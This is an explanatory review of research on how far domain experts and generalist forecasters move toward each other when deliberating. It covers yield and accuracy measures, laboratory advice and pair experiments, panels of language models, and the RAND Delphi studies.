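# Which side yields when domain experts and generalist forecasters deliberate together

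## What it means to yield, and how it is measured

Judgmental forecasting uses human judgement, rather than a statistical model alone, to estimate how likely future events are, usually as a probability. Governments, companies and charities rely on it when data are scarce, for example to judge whether a ceasefire will hold or how likely a severe pandemic is in the next ten years. Experts on the subject and people who are good at forecasting in general often give different probabilities. One popular way to handle the difference is to let the two groups exchange arguments and then forecast again. Either group may move toward the other, and may become more or less accurate by doing so.

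A *domain expert* is a person with recognised training, publications or work experience in the subject of the forecast. A *generalist forecaster* forecasts across many subjects without special training in them. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a record of high accuracy, mostly on questions whose answers became known within about two years. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, which gave the title to its top 2% of forecasters at the end of each year. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament.

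In practice, studies apply the labels "expert" and "generalist" more loosely. A 2022 tournament on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, brought together experts and superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that its experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalist researchers at think tanks. In their own 2023 follow-up project, several people in the expert group also had strong public records of short-run forecasting. A gap between "experts" and "generalists" can therefore partly reflect how the organisers recruited each group.

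### Why either side might give way

The obvious reason for generalists to yield is that experts know which reports to trust and which trends are artefacts, and much of that knowledge is never published.

The case for the expert yielding rests on a different skill, turning information into probabilities. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, split forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a systematic lean toward numbers that are too high or too low. Partial information is the share of the relevant signals that the forecaster has picked up. Noise is scatter unrelated to the outcome. To illustrate the difference between information and noise, they describe forecasters estimating the chance that two tosses of a coin will both land heads. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail, and that swing reflects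 information. A forecaster who mistakes the toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss will swing between the same two numbers, but that swing is noise. A single event isn't enough to tell information from noise.

Satopää and colleagues fitted this model to the Good Judgment Project's data and found that superforecasters owed their success more to low noise than to unusually sharp reading of the news. Removing all noise from the comparison groups would have cut their error score by roughly 50%, compared with roughly 25% each for removing bias and supplying the missing information. This suggests that an expert might do well to move toward a generalist who knows less, because the generalist's forecasts are less noisy.

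That may not carry over very far, though. IARPA chose questions on scattered subjects, from bond yields to Ebola, to keep specialised knowledge from deciding the scores, and the analysis kept only yes-or-no questions open for 180 days or less. These conditions largely suit generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts forecasting within their own field and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament. Hardly anyone has a track record on forecasts that span decades.

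The psychologist Ilan Yaniv gave people advice on questions they had already answered and measured how much weight they put on it. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, he reports that more knowledgeable people discounted the advice more, and that advice counted for less the further it was from a person's first opinion. If that holds outside the laboratory, experts will move less than generalists regardless of who is right, and two groups that start very far apart will hardly move.

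### The measure

Psychologists who study advice have a standard procedure, the judge-advisor system. One person, the judge, estimates an unknown quantity, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final one. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* credits the usual measure of influence to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997 and by Yaniv and Kleinberger in 2000, and *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes it as still the most common. Applied to two sides who each advise the other, it gives a definition of *yield*:

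yield = (own forecast after − own forecast before) / (other side's forecast before − own forecast before)

A yield of 0 means a side did not move, a yield of 1 means it fully adopted the other side's starting forecast, and a negative yield means it moved away from that forecast. Laboratory researchers typically record negative values as 0, which raises their averages slightly. It is better to keep the negative values when two camps are in open dispute. The measure is also unreliable when the sides start close together. If they start one percentage point apart, a two-point fluctuation gives a yield of 2 or −2.

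*Convergence* is the shrinking of the gap, whichever side moved. The share of the gap that closes equals the sum of the two sides' yields.

Suppose an expert puts an event at 40% and a generalist puts it at 10%. They talk, and afterwards the expert says 25% and the generalist 13%. The expert moved 15 of the 30 points between them, a yield of 0.5. The generalist moved 3 of the 30, a yield of 0.1. The gap shrank by 60%, from 30 points to 12, mostly because the expert moved.

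Yield can also be measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. The *log-odds* of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p), and on that scale the expert's yield is 0.39 and the generalist's 0.17. The expert still yields more, but the contrast is milder. For small probabilities, the choice of scale can change the conclusion. If a generalist starts at 0.1%, facing an expert at 20%, and ends at 1%, the generalist's yield is under 0.05 in percentage points, which most readers would call no movement, but 0.42 in log-odds. Log-odds reflect the strength of the evidence a person must have accepted. To go from 0.1% to 1%, the generalist needs evidence about ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. Percentage points reflect what the change means for a decision, such as how much to spend on prevention. Both scales are legitimate, and readers of a study of rare catastrophes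 need both.

### Agreement and accuracy

The measures so far do not cover accuracy, which forecasters commonly score with the *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are more accurate.

| | Before | After | Yield in points | Yield in log-odds | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
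|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 40% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.5625 | 0.16 → 0.0625 |
| Generalist | 10% | 13% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.81 → 0.7569 | 0.01 → 0.0169 |

If the event happens, the expert's large concession made their forecast less accurate, and the generalist's small one made theirs slightly more accurate. If it does not happen, the expert's concession helped and the generalist's hurt slightly. The conversation and the convergence are the same in both cases.

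A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster was right to move, since a 25% forecast is not wrong just because the event occurred. The average score over many questions of the same kind is a better test, and it improves as forecasts get closer to the true frequency. The expert's move from 40% to 25% therefore improves the average score if such events happen less than 32.5% of the time (the midpoint), and the generalist's move from 10% to 13% improves it if they happen more than 11.5% of the time. Both moves improve it if the frequency is between those two figures.

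Finding this out takes many resolved questions. If the same pair made the same moves on many unrelated questions, and the events happened 20% of the time, the expert's average gain would be 0.0375 per question, but on any one question the score would either improve by 0.0975 or worsen by 0.2025. About 40 questions would have to resolve before the average gain reached twice its standard error. The generalist's smaller move would need about 90. These figures are optimistic, because real questions differ from one another and often have correlated outcomes. Satopää and colleagues simulated between 10 and 200 questions to see how quickly their estimates stabilized, and their actual comparisons used between 87 and 191.

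Two reasonable people who pool what they know can end up outside the range of their original forecasts. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses a rule called upco, which in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own by multiplying the two sets of odds. The expert's 40% is odds of 2 to 3, the generalist's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the product is 2 to 27, or about 7%, which is lower than either forecast. Both thought the event less likely than not, and if their reasons were independent, those reasons add up. The expert's yield would be 1.10 and the generalist's −0.10, though neither behaved unreasonably.

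That result holds if both people began from even odds. If both had begun from a base rate of 21%, the 40% would count as evidence for the event and the 10% as evidence against it, and the combined figure would be about 22%. The yields would be about 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. So the "correct" yield depends on where each person started before learning anything, and on how much of their evidence they already shared. Few studies collect this information.

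Theoretical work suggests that consensus is weak evidence of truth. *A Note on Prediction Markets* (2017) analyses two experts who take turns announcing forecasts, each learning from the other's announcement, until neither has reason to change. It recounts an example by Dutta and Polemarchakis in which the pair reach complete consensus if one expert speaks first but only limited consensus if the other does. Giving an expert extra information can also weaken the consensus. Lasting disagreement does not prove that someone is being stubborn. The classical theorems that guarantee agreement assume that people update on the same data from suitably compatible starting beliefs. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion in an online forum, cites recent proofs that people can update correctly and still polarise when their beliefs on several matters are interdependent. *Subjective-probability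 forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the 2022 tournament "materially moved the other's views" in four months of discussion.

### Movements that look like yielding

A forecast can change between the start and end of a study for reasons that have nothing to do with the other side.

News is the most common reason forecasts move without one side yielding to the other. The 2023 project on AI risk ran in April and May of that year, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The median forecast on the concerned side, made up of domain experts, fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic stood near 0.1%. This looks like a yield of 0.2, but Rosenberg and colleagues report that six of the eleven concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, and that three of those six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public were responding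 to AI. Forecasts also move when there is no news. One Good Judgment Project question asked whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. A forecaster who said 40% in September and 25% in November might only have been responding to the approaching deadline.

Forecasts can also change without any deliberation. A noisy forecaster gives different answers when asked the same question twice, and people keep thinking on their own. One participant in the 2023 project lowered their forecast after reflecting on how often other species had died out once humans arose, and it is hard to say whether the discussion or their own thinking prompted this. The problem is worse when organisers recruit people because their earlier forecasts were extreme, since extreme answers tend to be less extreme on a second asking. Taking a fresh first forecast after recruitment, as the 2023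 project did, removes much of this effect.

A panel's median forecast can change a lot when members drop out or when one member revises a forecast. If five people forecast 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 40%, the median is 10%. If the two lowest forecasters leave, the median rises to 30%, though nobody has changed their mind. If all five stay and only the middle one moves, to 28%, the median nearly triples. People who leave may well differ from those who stay, and *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?* (Clements, 2020) examines that question in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a panel of economists. Among the sceptics in the 2023 project, the median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% while the mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the group moved slightly toward the other side by the median and away from it by the mean. Five sceptics had raised their forecasts, four had lowered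 them, and one more had changed a forecast only to correct a typing error.

Finally, a stated forecast may not be the forecaster's belief. Satopää and colleagues noticed that superforecasters pushed their numbers too close to zero in the last days before a question closed. They suggest that a forecaster who wants to come first may report 0.5% while believing 5%, because the gamble nearly always earns a slightly better score. In a debate, forecasters could also misreport their beliefs by conceding out of politeness or by refusing to move out of loyalty to their own side.

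### What a clean test needs

Most of these problems could be avoided by having each participant write down a private forecast before seeing anyone else's, and another at the end. Albrecht (2023) used a version of this design in *Hidden Agendas*. Members of some groups made individual estimates, read everyone's estimates and reasons under pseudonyms, and then gave a second estimate alone, while other groups just talked on a video call. Albrecht also secretly paid half the members of some groups to steer the result. Private forecasts can still be dishonest when participants have incentives like these.

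The test also needs a randomly assigned control group that answers the same questions on the same dates without talking to the other side. In the earlier example, an expert fell from 40% to 25%. If similar experts who talked to nobody fell from 40% to 32% over the same weeks, the conversation accounts for only 7 of the 15 points, and the yield due to it is about 0.23 rather than 0.5. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, but it selected superforecasters for their performance, so no control group exists for them.

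Last, enough of the questions must resolve. This is the hardest requirement for studies of expert disagreement to meet, because the disagreements people most want to settle concern events decades away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name slow feedback on accuracy as one of the central obstacles in that field. Researchers can measure today how far each side moved on a forecast about 2100, but to judge whether it should have moved, they must wait or rely on how the same people did on questions that closed sooner.

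## Pairs and small groups in the laboratory: how much weight the better judge gets

A psychologist who flashes a pattern at two people knows immediately which of them saw it correctly, without having to wait for an outcome. After a few hundred trials, the psychologist also knows which partner is the better judge and can compare the weight that partner's opinion received with the weight it deserved. Laboratory studies can therefore show whether the worse judge is the one who yields. However, their questions take only seconds to answer, and the better judge is rarely an expert in the ordinary sense.

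### The weight each judge deserves

Suppose two people estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent and not systematically high or low. A weighted average of their estimates has the smallest typical error when each person's weight is proportional to 1/variance, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation of that person's errors. If the standard deviations are 10 and 20, the variances are 100 and 400 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8² × 100 + 0.2² × 400 = 80, which is a standard deviation of 8.9. A plain average has a variance of 125 and a standard deviation of 11.2, which is worse than the better judge alone.

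So the weaker judge's estimate should get some weight, but less than the better judge's. A plain average beats the better judge only if the weaker judge's spread is less than about 1.7 times the better judge's. The formula doesn't include credentials, so if a generalist's forecasts scatter less than an expert's, as the low noise of superforecasters suggests they sometimes do, the expert should yield more.

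In the example, both people arrive at the ideal estimate if the better judge yields 0.2 and the weaker one yields 0.8. The better judge improves on their original estimate with any yield up to 0.4, but does worse beyond that. The weaker judge improves with every step up to 0.8, and even adopting the better judge's estimate entirely leaves them with a spread of 10 instead of 20.

The formula assumes independent errors, but an expert and a generalist who read the same reports will share some mistakes, which lowers the weight the weaker judge deserves. In the example, a correlation of 0.25 between their errors cuts that weight from 0.2 to 0.125, and a correlation of 0.5 cuts it to zero. The formula also assumes that both people know the spread of each person's errors, which forecasters on long-range questions almost never do.

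### Advice from someone who knows more, or less

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then withdrew feedback and offered advice in a test session. People took more advice from advisers who were more experienced than themselves, and the amount rose with the gap in experience, as it should. Even the experienced judges took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer put down to a reluctance to reject help completely. Giving a novice a little weight is also statistically sound under the 1/variance rule, provided the novice's errors are independent of the experienced judge's.

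The experienced judges in *Taking advice* took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments as on the others, apparently to share responsibility for a possible error. This result is harder to defend on grounds of accuracy. If experts behave this way on a panel about catastrophic risk, they will yield partly because the question is frightening, however good or bad the other side's arguments are.

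People move in the right direction when they get advice, but not far enough. On average they go about 30% of the way toward it, when going halfway would be sensible if they had no reason to think the adviser better or worse than themselves. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting. They also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. Bonaccio and Dalal's (2006) review, *Advice taking and decision-making*, is a standard reference for the finding that people favour their own first estimate. *Social information use and social information waste*, a later paper, covers five kinds of experiment and lists 45 studies in which people made too little use of what others knew and four in which they made too much.

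If each of the two judges above moves the habitual 30% of the way toward the other, the better judge ends with a spread of 9.2, close to the best possible 8.9, while the weaker judge ends with 14.3. Real novices will do somewhat better than that, because people listen more to experienced advisers. Still, if everyone discounts advice by a similar amount, the people who know less account for most of the lost accuracy.

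Whether people would still discount advice in a proper debate depends partly on why they do it. One explanation is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but see only the adviser's conclusion. Most of these experiments give the advice as a bare number, so a panel that exchanges long written reasons might discount less. The other explanation is that people are attached to their first opinion, and Yaniv (2012) found evidence for this. Some participants saw other people's estimates without knowing the question, so they could not form a view of their own. In all the studies, their estimates were more accurate than those of participants who knew the question, because they weighed the opinions without bias. They were also less confident in their estimates.

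People are also more likely to use advice from experienced or confident advisers, and advice they have had to pay for, according to *Too arrogant for their own good*, which summarises earlier work. In Delphi panels, confidence helps determine who changes an estimate between rounds. Confidence is a good guide to whom to follow only if confident people are right more often. A line of experiments on pairs tested how much a person's confidence can convey.

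### Pairs who share their confidence

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, gave pairs of people a hard visual task. Each trial had two 85-millisecond displays of six striped patches, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast. Each partner privately chose the display they thought contained that patch. When they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, and then learned the correct one. The researchers used each person's choices to calculate a sensitivity, which is inversely proportional to the spread of that person's perceptual errors. They did the same for the pair's joint answers.

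They then compared four accounts of what partners convey to each other. For each account, the table gives the pair's joint sensitivity in terms of the partners' individual sensitivities, s1 and s2, and the equivalent error spread when the better partner's spread is 10.

| What the partners pass on | Joint sensitivity | Joint spread if the weaker partner has 20 | Joint spread if the weaker partner has 30 |
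|---|---|---|---|
| Only their choices, with a coin toss to settle disputes | (s1 + s2)/2 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| Only their choices, until feedback shows whom to follow | the larger of s1 and s2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Their confidence | (s1 + s2)/√2 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| What they saw and how reliable it is, separately | √(s1² + s2²) | 8.9 | 9.5 |

The bottom row is the 1/variance rule again, and a pair that follows it never does worse than its better member. The row above it is the confidence-sharing model. If s1 is the better partner's sensitivity and s2 the weaker partner's, the pair beats the better partner under this model when (s1 + s2)/√2 > s1, which simplifies to s2 > (√2 − 1) × s1, or about 0.41 × s1. If the weaker partner is less than 41% as sensitive, the better partner does better alone. When the better partner's spread is 10, that happens once the weaker partner's spread passes 24.

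The loss arises even if both partners are honest and modest. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, explain it with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler overstepped the line. Each umpire's confidence is the size of the overstep he perceived divided by the spread of the noise in his perception. The other umpire hears only this ratio, so he cannot tell a large overstep seen through noise from a small one seen clearly. Adding the two confidences weights each umpire's perception by 1/spread instead of 1/variance. If the spreads are 10 and 20, the weaker umpire gets a weight of 0.33 when he should get 0.2.

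The data followed the model closely. In the 2010 study's first experiment, the partners had similar sensitivities, and the 15 pairs beat their better members. In the next experiment, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials. On those trials the pairs did no better than the better partner. Most pairs did worse than the better partner when one partner's sensitivity fell below 40% of the other's. The model predicts that a pair's advantage over its better member rises linearly with the similarity of their sensitivities, with a slope and an intercept of 0.71 each. The measured slope was 0.6 and the intercept 0.74.

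Adolescents show much the same pattern. In *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, which covers 34 pairs in two age groups, joint sensitivity averaged 1.13 times the better member's in the younger group and 1.25 times in the older. The confidence-sharing formula, applied to the partners' average similarity, gives 1.20 and 1.24.

Two more experiments in the 2010 study separated talking from learning the answers. Fourteen pairs who could see each other's choices and the correct answers but could not talk did no better than their better member. Eleven pairs who could talk but never learned the correct answers outperformed their better member. This is mildly encouraging for panels on distant risks, whose members cannot check their answers either, but it applies only to partners of similar ability. The noise experiment's less encouraging result also has limited relevance to experts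 and generalists, who usually know which of them is the expert. Its pairs could not tell who had become the weaker judge, because neither partner knew about the added noise.

The way partners communicate also matters. In 2012 Bahrami and colleagues always gave the noise to the same member of each pair, again without telling anyone. Fifteen pairs talked, while another fifteen silently marked their confidence on a line on the screen. According to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, talking pairs lost out when one member was much weaker, but pairs that used the line did not. Pairs of similar ability, however, gained less from the line than from talking. This is an argument for having panel members exchange numbers before they talk when their skill on a question is very unequal.

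### Equality bias

The noise experiments leave open what happens when partners know who is better. Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision making across cultures*, estimated how heavily each partner weighed the other's opinion and compared it with the weight that would have made the pair most accurate. According to the University College London summary in Medical Xpress, *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), the researchers paired 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China, and each pair did 256 trials of a similar visual task with a screen between the partners. Each man gave his answer and his confidence. When the two disagreed, the researchers picked one at random to make the final decision.

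When partners disagreed, the better one was right about 70% of the time. He should have chosen his partner's answer in 30% of the disagreements he settled, but did so in more than 40%. The weaker partner should have deferred in about 70% of the disagreements he settled, but did so in about 50%. Both men therefore gave the weaker partner's opinion too much weight. Since each settled about half the disagreements, the pairs adopted the better man's answer less than 55% of the time.

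The 30% benchmark makes sense only if the arbitrator can tell from the confidence ratings which disagreements the weaker partner has got right. An arbitrator who sides with the weaker partner on a random 30% of disagreements will be right 58% of the time, while one who always follows the better partner will be right 70% of the time. Where the ratings are a poor guide to who is right, the better partner should yield on fewer than 30% of disagreements, and the error that Mahmoodi and colleagues found is larger than the summary suggests.

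Partners still made the error of weighting their judgments almost equally when the researchers showed them how well each was doing, secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, or paid them for correct joint decisions. The error also appeared in all three countries. All the participants were men, and the task, which involved judging stripes on a screen, is not one in which people have professional reputations. Members of a real panel know one another's job titles, so professional status may affect the weights in a way it could not in this experiment.

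The advice studies, in which people overweight themselves, agree with this result about the weaker judge, who moves too little in both. The results differ for the better judge. A person who takes advice but is solely responsible for the final answer tends to hold on to a first estimate, whereas a person who shares the answer with a partner gives the partner a say. Bahrami, the senior researcher on the pairs study, suggested that people may not want sole responsibility for a joint decision and may not want to ignore the other person. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that they may want to avoid conflict. It also notes that members of small groups come to express similar levels of confidence, so confidence no longer shows them whom to follow.

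In the experiments in *Reciprocity of social influence*, participants gave more weight to partners who had often given way to them than to partners who rarely had. They were led to believe that these partners were human. They did not reciprocate in this way with a computer, although they took plenty of advice from it. If panellists behave like this, each side yields partly because the other has, and a sceptic who concedes a point early may get a concession back that has little to do with the evidence.

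In a 2016 follow-up, *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, pairs whose members first judged independently gave the less reliable partner too much weight. When partners could influence each other from the start, the more reliable one rightly dominated the joint decision. The private first forecasts that a clean test needs may therefore also make people slightly too willing to compromise. But according to the same paper, social influence can hinder joint decisions under good conditions, so this result is a poor reason to drop private forecasts altogether.

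### When a larger group gains from talking

Groups of four or five mostly listen to whoever sounds sure. In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) measured when this makes groups more accurate. They ran 969 face-to-face discussions among 211 teams, on topics such as geographic distances, historical dates and stock prices. Each member gave an estimate and a confidence level before the team talked. The researchers then compared the team's accuracy after the discussion with the accuracy of the average first estimate.

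Discussion helped some teams and hurt others, though participants nearly always expected it to help. The best predictor of the outcome was whether a team's more accurate members were also its more confident ones before discussion began, which Silver, Mellers and Tetlock call collective calibration. Teams that had it were more likely to improve. When the least accurate member was the most certain, discussion tended to spread the error to the rest of the team.

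This makes accuracy depend on a property of the group that its members cannot easily see. A well-calibrated person can still mislead a group if the others understate how much they know. In a mixed panel, it matters whether experts who are wrong sound less certain than experts who are right, and whether the same is true of the generalists.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports much larger gains. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Afterward, everyone answered all eight again alone. The analysis of the group answers uses the 280 groups with complete data.

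The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of the 1,400 first answers that group members gave. But a single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged several groups, because discussion made answers more alike within groups and more different between them. Individuals also improved, with their error falling by 31%. This was not just the effect of a second try, because averages of second answers to undiscussed questions improved by less than 3%.

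Navajas and colleagues simulated seven rules that the groups might have used to reach their answers. One took the most confident member's estimate, another weighted everyone by confidence, and a third weighted people by how little they later changed their minds. Others used the plain mean or gave less weight to extreme answers. The real groups were more accurate than all seven rules. In a laboratory repeat with 100 students, participants mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together, rating this 7.7 out of 10 on average. They rated following whoever spoke with more confidence between 6.0 and 6.9, depending on the question, and following those least willing to change their minds no higher than 3.3.

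This study is the best evidence here that discussion can do more than change how much weight each existing opinion gets. One person may remember how many floors the tower has and another may know the height of a floor, and together they can reach an answer that neither had. The study is weaker evidence about who should yield, because Navajas and colleagues did not identify a better judge in each group, and their "expert rule" picked the member who felt surest. The questions could also be answered by combining pieces of general knowledge, which is much less true of estimating the chance of a war within ten years.

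### Panels of language models

Researchers can rarely control what each member of a human panel knows. With a panel of language models, they can choose which documents each member receives and use three copies of the same model.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested groups of three AI models on 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. The models forecast separately, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The researchers scored each group's median forecast with log loss, which, like the Brier score, is lower for better forecasts but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Groups of three different models improved from 0.501 to 0.481 when all had the same information, a gain of about 4%. When each model had different information, the gain was similar, from 0.475 to 0.453, but too variable to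 be statistically significant. Groups of three copies of one model got slightly worse, from 0.525 to 0.545 with the same information and from 0.517 to 0.525 with different information, though neither change was significant.

Schneider and Schramm wanted to learn whether discussion helps by pooling what different panellists know, but they could not, because the extra information did not make even the first forecasts significantly more accurate. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. They gave three copies of one model up to 20 documents on each of 250 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. In one condition, every copy read all the documents. In the other, each copy read the same half of the documents plus a separate share of the rest, then exchanged arguments and cited documents with the other copies, but no probabilities.

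The split panel had a Brier score of 0.1647, and the panel with identical documents scored 0.1815. There, disagreement among the copies fell by about three quarters after one round and their errors became almost perfectly correlated, so averaging their forecasts could cancel almost none of the error. This panel did worse than a constant forecast of 23.2%, the share of questions that resolved yes, which would have scored 0.1782.

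The two panels also differed in whether they saw each other's probabilities, which makes them harder to compare. When Li and colleagues let the copies read everything but hid the probabilities, the score was 0.1649, practically the same as with split documents. On a further 231 questions, the split panel kept a clear lead, at 0.2212 against 0.2426. Discussion contributed little. A split panel that exchanged nothing already scored 0.1698, and the improvement to 0.1647 with discussion was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from averaging three separate readings of the evidence.

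In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put small AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in groups of three and asked them to talk until they agreed. When the groups estimated the number of disks in a jar, the agreed answer had an error of 0.164 in squared logarithmic units, compared with 0.195 for the average of the three opening estimates. Seeing one another's numbers without talking also helped, but less. Three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking, either on the jars or in a second task, judging whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper.

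Yet the best single model often beat the mixed group. Google's model alone was more accurate than the groups' agreed answers on the jars, and Anthropic's model alone was more accurate on the papers. In forecasts of 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup, the groups' combined answers beat the average of independent forecasts on 31 and matched the prices on Polymarket. Google's model alone did better still, although it had been the weakest of the three at judging papers. The groups gave their best member too little weight, and a researcher could not have identified that member beforehand. Anyone who convenes experts and generalists on a new kind of question faces the same difficulty.

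These models are a poor guide to how far people would move. After discussing the papers, the models privately gave second ratings that exactly matched the agreed rating for 82 of the 100 papers, while people typically move about 30% of the way toward advice. Models also don't have to face colleagues after conceding. And because the three companies train their models on overlapping text, the models don't differ from one another in the way that a virologist who has handled outbreaks differs from a generalist who has read about them.

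## Delphi experiments: who changes an estimate between rounds

Committee members who change their estimates do so in front of colleagues, some of whom may be senior. In a Delphi study, panellists instead answer a questionnaire alone, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. The organiser can compare the two sets of answers to see who changed their estimate and by how much and, on questions with a known answer, whether the change made it more accurate.

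Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and published it in 1963. The name refers to the Greek oracle. Dalkey thought it somewhat misleading because little about the method is oracular.

### How the rounds work

In a Delphi study, an organiser sends every panel member the same questions, such as when a certain technology will come into use. Members answer without consulting one another. The organiser then sends everyone the median answer and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers, without naming who gave which answer. Members answer again and may change their estimates. Many organisers also ask anyone in the top or bottom quarter to write down their reasons, which the organisers edit and circulate, and some collect counterarguments in a further round. After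 the planned rounds, the organiser reports the median of the last answers as the panel's estimate.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explains these features as remedies for the faults of face-to-face meetings. The person who talks most sways the group, though how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. Anonymity reduces that person's influence. A fixed summary between rounds keeps out talk about personal or group interests, which makes up much of what people say in meetings. Taking the median eases the pressure to conform because participants don't have to reach agreement. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) counts repetition, which lets people change their minds, as a fourth component.

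The median gives every panellist the same weight, so the Delphi method builds in the equality bias seen in the laboratory pairs. The better judges can still have more influence, but only if they hold their estimates while the others move toward them.

Delphi has a good record in laboratory comparisons. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, counts twelve studies in which Delphi panels beat "statistical groups", two in which they lost, and two ties. A statistical group is the pooled first answers of people who never saw any feedback. Delphi panels also beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. The comparison with statistical groups matters most here, because any advantage over pooled first answers must come from people changing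 their estimates between rounds, on balance for the better.

### Holdouts and swingers

The theory of errors is the usual explanation for why a Delphi panel's average becomes more accurate between rounds. Dalkey divided the panel on each question into *holdouts*, who give the same answer twice, and *swingers*, who change theirs. If the holdouts start out more accurate than the swingers, and the swingers move toward the group's average, the average moves toward the holdouts and so toward the truth.

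Suppose the true answer is 100 and five panellists, A to E, start at 90, 110, 150, 180 and 300. A and B keep their estimates, and D and E each move halfway to the median.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 90 | 110 | 150 | 180 | 300 | 150 | 166 |
| D and E move halfway to the median | 90 | 110 | 150 | 165 | 225 | 150 | 148 |
| C also changes, to 120 | 90 | 110 | 120 | 165 | 225 | 120 | 142 |

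The mean improves as soon as D and E move, but the median stays at 150, and would stay there even if all five adopted it. The median shifts only if someone crosses it, as C does in the last row. Seeing the median gives nobody a reason to cross it, so C must have remembered something on a second look, or learned something from the others' reasons or the spread of their answers.

If the true answer is instead 300, E was exactly right and moved halfway toward people who were wrong. The same three moves increase the mean's error from 134 to 158 and the median's from 150 to 180, even though the panel converges just as much as before. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes more generally how a crowd can herd toward a very poor answer when people repeatedly share and update their opinions.

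The theory works only if accurate panellists keep their estimates, whether or not they recognise that they should, and most of the panel does not share the same mistake. According to Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, panellists further from the truth must change their opinions more than those closer to it, and the changes must generally be toward the truth. In a panel of domain experts and generalist forecasters, the side that is less accurate on a particular question should therefore yield more, whichever side that is.

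### The RAND experiments

In 1968 Dalkey's team at RAND paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students could not know the answers but could make informed guesses, which the researchers could check. Eleven groups followed the basic procedure and received medians and quartiles as feedback.

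Answers converged strongly in the second round, but accuracy improved much less. Of 220 questions, the group's median became more accurate on 89, less accurate on 51, and did not change on 80, so 64% of the medians that changed became more accurate. In each of the eleven groups, at least as many medians improved as worsened.

The holdouts were more accurate than the swingers in the first round, partly because most of them had started near the median. The further a student's answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it. A group's median is usually closer to the truth than a typical member's answer, so a student could be an accurate holdout without knowing anything special about telephones in Africa.

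Dalkey plotted the size of each change against two distances, one to the median and one to the true answer. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed more. Dalkey described the two effects as a pull of the median and a pull of the truth, and found the first much stronger. The students never saw the true answers, so the pull of the truth must have come from something they already knew and had not fully used the first time.

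This result is consistent with Yaniv's finding that people give distant advice less weight. A student whose estimate is far from the median may change it by more than another student does but cross a smaller share of the gap, and so appear to yield less.

The RAND team also ran something close to a control group, having some students answer the same questions twice without feedback to see whether rethinking alone would help. After a day's wait, one group's median improved on nine questions and worsened on nine. After half an hour, another group's median improved on four and worsened on seven. When these groups did receive feedback, the first group's median improved on six questions and worsened on six, and the second's improved on nine and worsened on five. Dalkey concluded that feedback caused the gains. That is plausible, but with 20 questions per group the evidence is thin.

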